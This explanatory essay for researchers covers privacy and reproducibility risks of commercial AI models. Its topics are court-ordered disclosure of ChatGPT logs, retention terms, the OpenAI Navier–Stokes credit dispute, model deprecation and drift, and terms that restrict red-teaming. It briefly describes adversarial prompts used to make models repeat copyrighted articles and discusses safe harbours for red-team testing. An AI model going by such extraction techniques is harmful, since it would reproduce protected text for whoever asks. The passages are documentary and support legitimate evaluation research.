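OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have left the publishers dependent on searches and statistics from the company they were suing. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million logs after removing identifiers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed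 a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text.

It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for handing over its users' chats, because the publishers asked for them and the court ordered their disclosure. OpenAI's share of the responsibility is for having stored so many. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger said, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". That is a little harsh, because many users want to reopen old chats, which requires storing them in some form. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption for messages that even it couldn't read.

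### What the sample showed about copied text

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one conversation in 830,000. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also reports that the publishers' own experts found even lower rates, from 0.000002 percent for The Intercept to 0.00011 percent for the *Times* and the Daily News papers. The longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words.

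The experts also tried to make the models repeat articles. OpenAI's expert sent 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles and recovered 2.3 percent of their text on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public can't use. According to OpenAI's summary of their evidence in a partly redacted brief, they extracted partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works and, within those, recovered less than 4.4 percent of the text on average.

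If the sample is typical, even its tiny rate of verbatim copying would mean about 12,000 cases in every ten billion conversations, and OpenAI has stored tens of billions.

The publishers deny that the sample is typical. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. They also alleged that it had replaced millions of the conversations they had chosen and redacted the rest until they were "unusable". They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work on a substantial scale.

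Some of this has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it routinely compresses old logs to store them. But the publishers also say OpenAI claimed it couldn't search its records when it had already done so. In March, Wang faulted the company on a related point, finding that its designated witness was poorly prepared and that his lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

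No decision on the motion appears to have been published, and OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Verbatim copying could be common only if the missing conversations were very unusual. But the publishers also object to close summaries, which a search for identical wording would miss. Stein still has to decide whether training on the articles was fair use. He accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

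### What developers keep by choice

Most researchers will never have a chat involved in a lawsuit, but the developer's ordinary terms apply to every chat. These terms depend more on the type of account than on the company. The table lists the main terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by late 2025.

| Account | Trains on chats by default? | How long the company stores them | Who may read them |
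|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | OpenAI staff and contractors, for example to improve models or check for abuse |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | As users (Business) or administrators (Enterprise, Edu) decide, then up to 30 days | Administrators in some cases; OpenAI staff for abuse, support or legal demands |
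| OpenAI API | No | Usually up to 30 days; not at all with zero data retention | OpenAI staff for abuse, support or legal demands |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, if the user leaves the training switch on | Up to five years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Anthropic staff, mainly to check for abuse or improve models |
| Claude for Work, Claude for Education, Anthropic API | No | As the organisation decides for chats; usually up to 30 days for the API | Administrators in some cases; Anthropic staff for abuse or legal demands |
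| Gemini, personal account | Yes, unless the user turns activity off | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | Google's reviewers, including contractors |
| Gemini in a work or university account | No | As administrators decide | Administrators in some cases; Google's reviewers only with permission |
| Gemini API | Yes on the free service, no on the paid one | A limited period on the paid service, to check for abuse | Reviewers on the free service; staff checking for abuse on the paid one |

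Companies often change these terms and can add conditions for a new model, such as the 30-day storage rule for Claude Fable 5. Researchers should therefore read the current terms for their account and model before a study starts, and save a copy.

Anthropic made the largest of the recent changes in August 2025. Until then it had not trained on ordinary chats in personal accounts, unless a user sent feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. Under the new consumer terms, Free, Pro and Max users had to choose by 8 October whether to let Anthropic train on new and resumed chats. If they agreed, it would store the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The notice showed a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already turned on. The change did not affect business, education or API customers.

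Anthropic offered a real choice, and users can still turn the setting off. But a historian who had picked Claude because it did not train on her chats could have lost that protection by clicking a button to get back to work. If she then turns the setting off, the change will apply only to future training.

Switching to another developer gives little protection from courts, as the demand for five million Anthropic records shows. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) advises AI companies to expect similar orders and to build systems that can suspend deletion for particular users, regions or products.

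### An interview transcript in a personal account

Suppose a sociologist in Texas interviews an undocumented farm worker. Her consent form promises that only the research team will see the transcript, and that they will use it only for this study and destroy it after five years. She changes the man's name, pastes the transcript into her own ChatGPT Plus account and asks for the main themes.

She breaks the first promise as soon as she presses enter, even if nobody at OpenAI ever opens the chat, because OpenAI is not part of the research team. Changing the name helps only a little if the text still mentions his village, the month he crossed the border and the farm where he works. Removing names automatically, as OpenAI did for the court, would leave those details in place.

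If she has not turned training off, OpenAI may also use the interview to improve its models, which breaks the second promise. The risk that a future model would repeat his story is probably small, but he agreed to a study of farm labour, not to the training of models. The third promise now depends on OpenAI as well as on her. If she had deleted the chat in July 2025, the company would have had to keep a copy. If she had pasted the transcript in 2023 and left it in her account, it could have been among the 20 million conversations the newspapers' lawyers and consultants received.

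An immigration agency might be interested in the farm worker, even though a newspaper's lawyers are not. If a researcher receives a legal demand for her own files, she can ask her university to fight it. She can't do that for OpenAI's copy, because the demand would go to OpenAI, which would decide how to respond, perhaps without her knowing.

If she has already pasted the transcript, she should delete the chat, turn training off and tell her ethics board. In the United States, the Common Rule requires consent forms for most studies to describe how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential, so the board will need to decide whether to tell the farm worker. In Europe, the GDPR requires a university to have a written contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf, and a personal subscription doesn't include one.

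A ChatGPT Edu account would solve part of the problem. OpenAI would not train on the transcript by default, the university's administrators would control how long it was kept, and both court orders excluded Edu accounts. But OpenAI would still receive the text, and it reserves the right to keep deleted chats when the law requires it. The sociologist could use such an account honestly only if the consent form allowed the transcript to be shared with an outside company under contract to the university.

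The API is a less obvious choice because the 2025 preservation order covered it. OpenAI also doesn't train on API data by default, and none of the 20 million conversations came from the API. But only a zero data retention agreement would have kept API data from being preserved, because OpenAI can't preserve text it never stored.

Researchers can keep all three promises by running a model on the university's own computer, provided the computer is secure and they delete their copies on time. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025) used this approach for a 9,262-word interview with a Norwegian operating-room nurse. They ran the open-weight model Mistral-7B offline on a powerful personal computer with a gaming graphics card and 32 gigabytes of memory.

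The model gave Vikan and colleagues limited help and saved them no time. It did better after they translated the interview into English with a second language model. If the translation tool doesn't also run locally, the transcript will be sent to an outside server. The team finished its tests in January 2025 with a small model, and researchers can now run much better ones on similar machines.

Vikan and colleagues still needed the participants' consent, even though they ran the model locally and the nurse's words never had to reach an AI company for the analysis. They got approval from Norway's research data agency, wrote to everyone in the original study to explain the new use, and obtained their written agreement.

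## The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

A researcher's unpublished ideas can reach an AI company the same way an interview transcript can. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who is employed by Anthropic, worked together for about a year on equations that describe fluids. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Quanta Magazine reported that on 8 September 2026, 12 hours after Buckmaster announced their results, OpenAI announced a proof that went further. Buckmaster wants to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts.

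The two sides disagree about how OpenAI came to attempt the proof and who deserves credit for it. Neither disputes that the proof is correct. OpenAI checked it with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* compares a blowup to bathwater that spins faster and faster around the drain without limit. Real water can't do that, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its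 seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

The official problem has four versions, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can blow up. C and D also allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and under the force it forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. Using a force is a "controversial loophole", according to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

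In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a blowup can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at different scales, then proved that an exact one exists. They used AI heavily, and the proof has a Lean version.

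The September dispute is about the forced problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, devised the basic method. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) presents it in simplified form. The equation can be written as N(u) = f, where u is the flow, f is the outside force, and N stands for the laws of motion. The method starts with a flow u and adds a fine ripple, chosen so that N(u + ripple) is almost equal to N(u). The force then hardly changes, although the flow varies more sharply. Adding ever finer ripples close to the moment of blowup can make the flow break down while the force stays smooth.

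Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a simpler equation. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that also worked for two more equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Tao thought their variant would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

### Two accounts of the same week

Buckmaster dates the Euler result to 15 August. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Lean verified the first AI-generated proof on 22 August, and the pair then began turning it into readable papers.

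OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It was training a powerful new model and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open problems. The agents were copies of the model that could use tools and exchange messages. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then concentrated on Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September.

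On 3 September Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI after hearing that news of the pair's progress had reached the company. The mathematician replied, asking for details and offering computing power. Three days later Buckmaster spoke with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research. According to Willison's (2026) summary of Buckmaster's account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI offered to wait for the pair to publish, or to let Buckmaster write the paper on OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

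Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". He says he brought up Alpöge's employer because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair as first. It believed at the time that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and it still recognises that they were first to obtain the forced Euler result.

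Buckmaster wrote of the Codex drafts, "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer." He wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used", and said he was accusing nobody. OpenAI replied on 8 September that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

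The next evening OpenAI went further, telling *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI may have checked its records in the meantime, but the sentence the magazine quotes includes no reason for the change.

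### How an unpublished idea could reach a developer

OpenAI admits that rumours prompted its effort. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too". Even a vague rumour helps, because it suggests that a famous problem is within reach. A rumour that mentioned an external force would have helped much more, because it would have pointed to the method.

Buckmaster called OpenAI's use of forcing "a bright red flag", since he knew of almost nobody else working that way. But two of the four official versions of the problem, C and D, allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents different versions. Any agents assigned C or D would have considered forcing. The messages that OpenAI's staff received before they started could show what the rumour contained. The full set of dated prompts, including those written midway, when OpenAI used Codex to combine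 the agents' best ideas, could show whether anyone passed on a hint. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts.

Joseph Perla, who runs a software company called TrustedRouter, told Axios that all AI labs read customers' chats and copy ideas from them every day. He gave no evidence in the remark that Smithsonian Magazine quotes. OpenAI's internal access records could show whether staff read Buckmaster's conversations, if the records are complete and an outsider can check them. A record that someone on the mathematics team had opened his sessions in late August would be strong evidence against OpenAI.

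A customer's account type and privacy settings determine whether OpenAI may train on their sessions, and Live Science reports that it is unclear which type of account Buckmaster had. Removing his name from a draft would leave the mathematics in it. OpenAI's stronger denial covers August, when the breakthrough came, but not the earlier months of the project or any sessions that Alpöge ran from his own account.

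An auditor could search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. A search that found none would almost rule out this route. Any matches would show that the model was trained on the drafts, but not that they helped. To show that they helped, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without them, which would be very expensive.

Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, mathematicians in Dresden, have made a similar complaint. They believe that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of a conjecture about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and that this contributed to a result OpenAI announced in August. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and science, suggests that the two cases form a pattern. That is premature, because neither complaint has been confirmed, and so many mathematicians now discuss open problems with ChatGPT that some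 will see OpenAI solve theirs even if it never trains on their chats.

OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their method. The best evidence that the agents made the discovery independently is their Euler result. They found a blowup with no outside force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet proved, so the agents can't simply have copied it from the drafts.

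A resemblance between the Navier–Stokes proof and the Madrid method would be weak evidence of copying, because anyone could have read about the method. Steps that match the pair's unpublished drafts and appear nowhere else would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly". Mathematicians can compare the published versions, but only OpenAI has the 2.7 million messages that its agents exchanged while working on the proof.

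On the public evidence, a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort, and the agents probably reached the proof from published mathematics. The pair's work could have leaked through Codex, but no public evidence supports this. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, but none appears to have reported findings.

### Credit for published work

The complaint about citation has better evidence. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's paper and found that the first version did not cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI replaced it on the day of publication with a version that was a page longer. OpenAI corrected the omission quickly, but Buckmaster had publicly credited the two men the night before.

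Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University had made a similar complaint about an earlier OpenAI result on how densely spheres can be packed. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reports that he said the result relied on his 2016 paper, and quotes OpenAI's promise to make updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

Such omissions matter because a reader who sees only OpenAI's name may conclude that a machine did in a few days what people had spent years preparing. They do not show that OpenAI took anything private. Agents that search thousands of papers can lose track of where an idea came from, so a developer has to check the sources before it publishes. OpenAI would have lost little except some publicity by waiting a few days.

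### What academic norms would require

Mathematicians usually give priority to the first people to make a proof public, and recognise both groups when two find the same result independently. By that standard, Alpöge and Buckmaster have priority on the forced Euler equations, as OpenAI accepts, and OpenAI has priority on the forced Navier–Stokes problem. Starting work on a problem because a rival seems to have solved it is not plagiarism, but it can do harm. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their papers before they had finished making them readable, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality.

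The US government's policy on research misconduct defines plagiarism to include taking another person's ideas without giving appropriate credit. The policy applies to government-funded research, so it would not normally cover a company that funds its own research.

The closest academic rule concerns referees, the experts who assess unpublished manuscripts for journals. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, tells referees not to use what they learn for their own or anyone else's advantage, and to decline a manuscript that closely resembles one they are preparing themselves.

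A company that receives drafts through a coding tool is in a similar position to a referee, because customers send the drafts to get help, not to inform a competitor. But the rule for referees is hard to apply to the company. A referee knows what she has read and can step aside, whereas an AI company can't avoid every problem its customers work on. Its model could also reproduce an idea from a customer's draft without anyone at the company knowing, so its staff could honestly deny using the draft even if the idea had leaked through training. A workable rule would have to restrict the data rather than the staff, for example by excluding all unpublished research from training unless the customer agrees.

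### When the supplier is also a competitor

Scientists have long bought equipment from companies that do their own research, but a microscope maker does not receive its customers' slides. OpenAI sold Buckmaster the tool, received his drafts through it and then published on the problem he was approaching. The company also had far greater resources than Buckmaster, who paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, according to Live Science.

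Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas with colleagues. In remarks quoted by Live Science, he warned that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project has developed. Such secrecy would damage open science even if no developer ever misused a customer's data. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao, signed a declaration that rushed announcements raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions", Torres reports.

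Anthropic competes with mathematicians too. Tao notes that in November Alpöge used one of its internal models to produce a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A number theorist who moves her drafts from Codex to Claude is therefore still giving them to a company that works on famous problems.

The same rivalry affects how much weight to give each witness. Buckmaster is the main source for what OpenAI's staff said on 6 September, and his co-author's employer, Anthropic, gains when OpenAI looks bad. Buckmaster does not work there, and he says the collaboration was personal and had no backing from the company. He limited his claims to what he was told and asked for an investigation that could prove him wrong. Bubeck and OpenAI have at least as strong an interest in their own version. The dates are the most reliable part, because OpenAI's account of when it started largely agrees with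 Buckmaster's. The remarks on the call are harder to judge without a recording or notes made at the time.

A researcher can reduce the risk before starting. A chemist with an unpublished way to make a drug could use an account that excludes training by default, or run an open-weight model on her own computer. Her university could ask the developer for a contract that bars the developer's research teams from using her material. She should also keep dated copies of her drafts and of every session. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow has observed that a Lean file can serve as a timestamp for a mathematical proof. The file can show when a mathematician had the proof, but not whether someone else learned of it from her.

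## Closed models that change, disappear or restrict study

The Codex that Buckmaster used is a coding tool that OpenAI still sells. In March 2023, with three days' notice, OpenAI removed from its API an earlier language model, also called Codex, that specialised in writing programs. Researchers had built studies on it, but none of them had a copy because the model was closed. OpenAI had offered it as a free trial and had no obligation to keep it available, but after its removal outsiders could no longer check published results that relied on it.

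### Notice before a model disappears

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex. Willison (2023) called this a strategic mistake that shook people's confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with Codex in their abstracts. Some of these may only have mentioned Codex, but the search also missed papers published elsewhere. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that if a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original study was flawed or the models differ.

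OpenAI partly reversed the decision within days. According to The Decoder, the company said it hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time".

Notice periods are much longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. GPT-5, for example, will leave the API on 11 December 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its withdrawal. Preview models may be withdrawn with only about two weeks' notice. When a model is withdrawn, researchers also lose any versions they have adapted with their own data.

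OpenAI does not seem to have kept to this policy for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which many researchers have used. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, and it does not explain the shorter period in its schedule. The shutdown comes "without required notice", according to a complaint on the OpenAI Developer Forum.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, with its retirement on 22 January 2027 announced in November 2026. For a new model, Anthropic also gives a date before which it does not expect to retire it, usually a year after release. A doctoral project lasts three years or more, and peer review alone can take much of a year.

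People who use a model through a chat window have less protection. Willison recorded that in August 2025 OpenAI removed the older models from each ChatGPT account without notice as soon as the account received GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A psychologist studying how lonely people talk to GPT-4o would have had 15 days to finish.

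### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Some API names point to whichever version the developer currently prefers, which can change at any time. A snapshot, which usually has a date in its name, is meant to stay fixed. If the ecologist sorts half of her 10,000 abstracts in May and half in July under an undated name, a model update in June could produce an apparent rise in papers about beetles without causing an error message in her script.

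*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a recent study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper notes that neither this study nor similar ones state how precise their measurements are, which makes small shifts hard to tell from chance.

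The best-known evidence comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
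| Writing code that runs without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answering an opinion-poll question at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A happy number is one that reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.) GPT-3.5 instead improved on both mathematical tasks, and its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

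Much of GPT-4's decline came from a change in how it followed instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step about whether a number was prime, its answers averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, only enough for a yes or no.

Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. Developers often adjust the behaviour without repeating the expensive first stage of training. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", without either version really checking.

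Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 primes and 500 other numbers. The resulting figures, given in the table, still show a large drop, probably because the two teams chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in five. The March version could probably recognise these easy cases and guessed on the hard ones. The June version answered "not prime" about 99 percent of the time.

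The objection is strongest for the code. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 percent of its programs were correct, compared with 52 percent in March. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

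A change in behaviour can harm research as much as a loss of ability, however. A script that expected bare code would have failed in June even though the code had improved. The change in answers to the medical questions is easier to miss. GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2 percent of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Chance explains only part of such changes. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its poll answers between March and June, whereas asking the same version twice changed 2.8 percent of answers for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version.

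Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this study today. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and was due to shut down the June version in October. It had already shut down the two GPT-3.5 versions. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' answers, so others can still check the scoring, but they can't run new prompts on the models. In October 2026 someone on the OpenAI Developer Forum was looking for archived answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

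### Which conclusions need an open-weight model

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, work out which conclusions a closed model can support. Their answer depends on what the researcher wants to show:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing at all | Yes | Yes |
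| Produce a solution that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the model can be separated from the product around it | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its answers | Only if both conditions hold and the developer gives enough information | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need the training data or code |

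A proof that Lean has checked remains correct after the developer retires the model that found it. Similarly, one transcript in which Claude recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine shows that this can happen. But if a pharmacologist reports that Claude does this in 3 percent of conversations, the claim also covers future conversations, and it holds only if Claude stays the same.

Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Even a dated snapshot solves it only until the developer withdraws the snapshot. Chat products add variation because updates may reach users at different times and some products adapt their answers to a user's past conversations. Two members of a lab can therefore get different answers to the same question on the same day.

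The "credit assignment problem" arises because a commercial product contains more than a language model. The developer may add hidden instructions, web search, a calculator and filters. If an education researcher finds that ChatGPT does arithmetic better than an open-weight model, the reason may be a calculator rather than the model's training. She can still report that ChatGPT did better as a product, provided the version is fixed, but she can't say why. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, Claude was one of the few closed chat products whose developer published any of the hidden instructions.

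The "information restriction problem" concerns what a model calculates but does not show. Closed services mostly return only the text the model chooses, without the probabilities it gave to other possible tokens. A doctor who gets the answer "pneumonia" needs to know whether a blood clot in the lung came a close second. Asking the model for a percentage does not solve this, because the number it writes need not match its internal probabilities. (Those probabilities would also need checking against real diagnoses.)

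Linguists have the same difficulty. To test whether a model has absorbed how the physical world works, they might give it a story about a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater instead, then check whether it rates "leaves" as a more likely filling than "water". The model may not choose either word, so its answer alone can't show which one it considers more likely.

Most remedies for closed models are up to the developers. They could let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and offer the language model without the surrounding product. They could also return the probabilities of words the researcher specifies. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that let users choose an exact version and guaranteed lasting access to it.

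Researchers can do less, but they should report the version and the date they used it, explain why they needed a closed model, and limit their claims to match. They are also losing some controls. Chen and colleagues reduced random variation by using a low "temperature", which makes a model favour its most likely words. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in October 2026 and advises customers to steer the model through their instructions instead.

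Michaelov and colleagues turn their advice into a checklist with three questions for authors:

- Does the paper claim, or depend on, anything general about how a model behaves?
- If so, does it identify the system clearly, and is that system stable and available to others?
- Does it give enough information about the model to support the particular claim?

An author who answers "no" to the question about stability has to justify that answer. Studying how people use a popular product can be a good reason, because a researcher could learn little about this from an open-weight model with few users. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat a missing justification as grounds for rejection. They knew of only one research venue with a policy on closed models. That venue, ACL Rolling Review, handles papers on language technology and asks reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models.

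The checklist is reasonable for research about models, but many researchers use models only as tools. The ecologist's conclusions are about beetles. She has already checked a sample of the labels, so if she also publishes all of them, retiring the model would not undermine her study. That would change if she recommended her prompt to other ecologists, because she would then be predicting how the model will behave for them.

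Michaelov and colleagues also argue that better reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose a closed model, but this is too strict when the model is used as a tool. If the ecologist's own checks show that a closed model labels 95 percent of abstracts correctly and an open-weight model 80 percent, the closed one will give her better data, even if the open-weight model gives the same labels every time. If the two do about equally well, she has little reason to accept the risks of the closed one. She doesn't need a powerful computer to use open-weight models, because several companies host them cheaply, and publicly accessible services in the United States and Europe let researchers examine such models' internal states for free.

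### Terms that limit testing

Developers also restrict research through their contracts. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar rule. What counts as competing is not always clear. A hospital group that uses ChatGPT output to train a small model to summarise Norwegian text is hardly a rival to OpenAI, but if it publishes the model, a company could build a product on it. The group may decide the legal risk is not worth taking.

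Usage policies restrict evaluators more directly, because they generally forbid the requests needed to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon or write racist abuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They cite the work of the artist Reid Southen, one of their co-authors, whom Midjourney banned after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

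A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues describe people who delay their work, share findings only with close contacts, or test for milder problems to stay out of trouble. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such caution is. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports firmer evidence from the same project, which compared the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research.

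Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or that developers offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. An appeal is easier to set up, but it helps researchers only after their work has been interrupted.

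Some companies now offer researchers legal protection. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting security flaws, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that join recognise good-faith testing as authorised. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, they also promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else sues. The scheme is voluntary, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had answered CyberScoop's questions by publication. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a safe harbour backed by the US government.

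OpenAI and Anthropic prefer their own arrangements for outside testing. OpenAI selects testers through an application process and commissions their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. It has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy tells testers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists and not to reveal it without notifying the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. This policy is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit before Anthropic fixes it, but it suits a study of political bias much less well, because publishing the result gives nobody a way to attack the system.

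### Testing the developers' reasons

Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and admits that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring models include declining use, reliability and making it easier for customers to choose. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that the company doesn't want to force people to switch every few months, but that no new model can match an old one on every prompt.

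Keeping a rarely used model available ties up expensive chips, but that cost doesn't explain why researchers have to lose access completely. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it can evidently keep old models running for customers who pay enough. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again. Either company could let researchers use retired models for, say, one week each quarter, which would take far less capacity than running them permanently.

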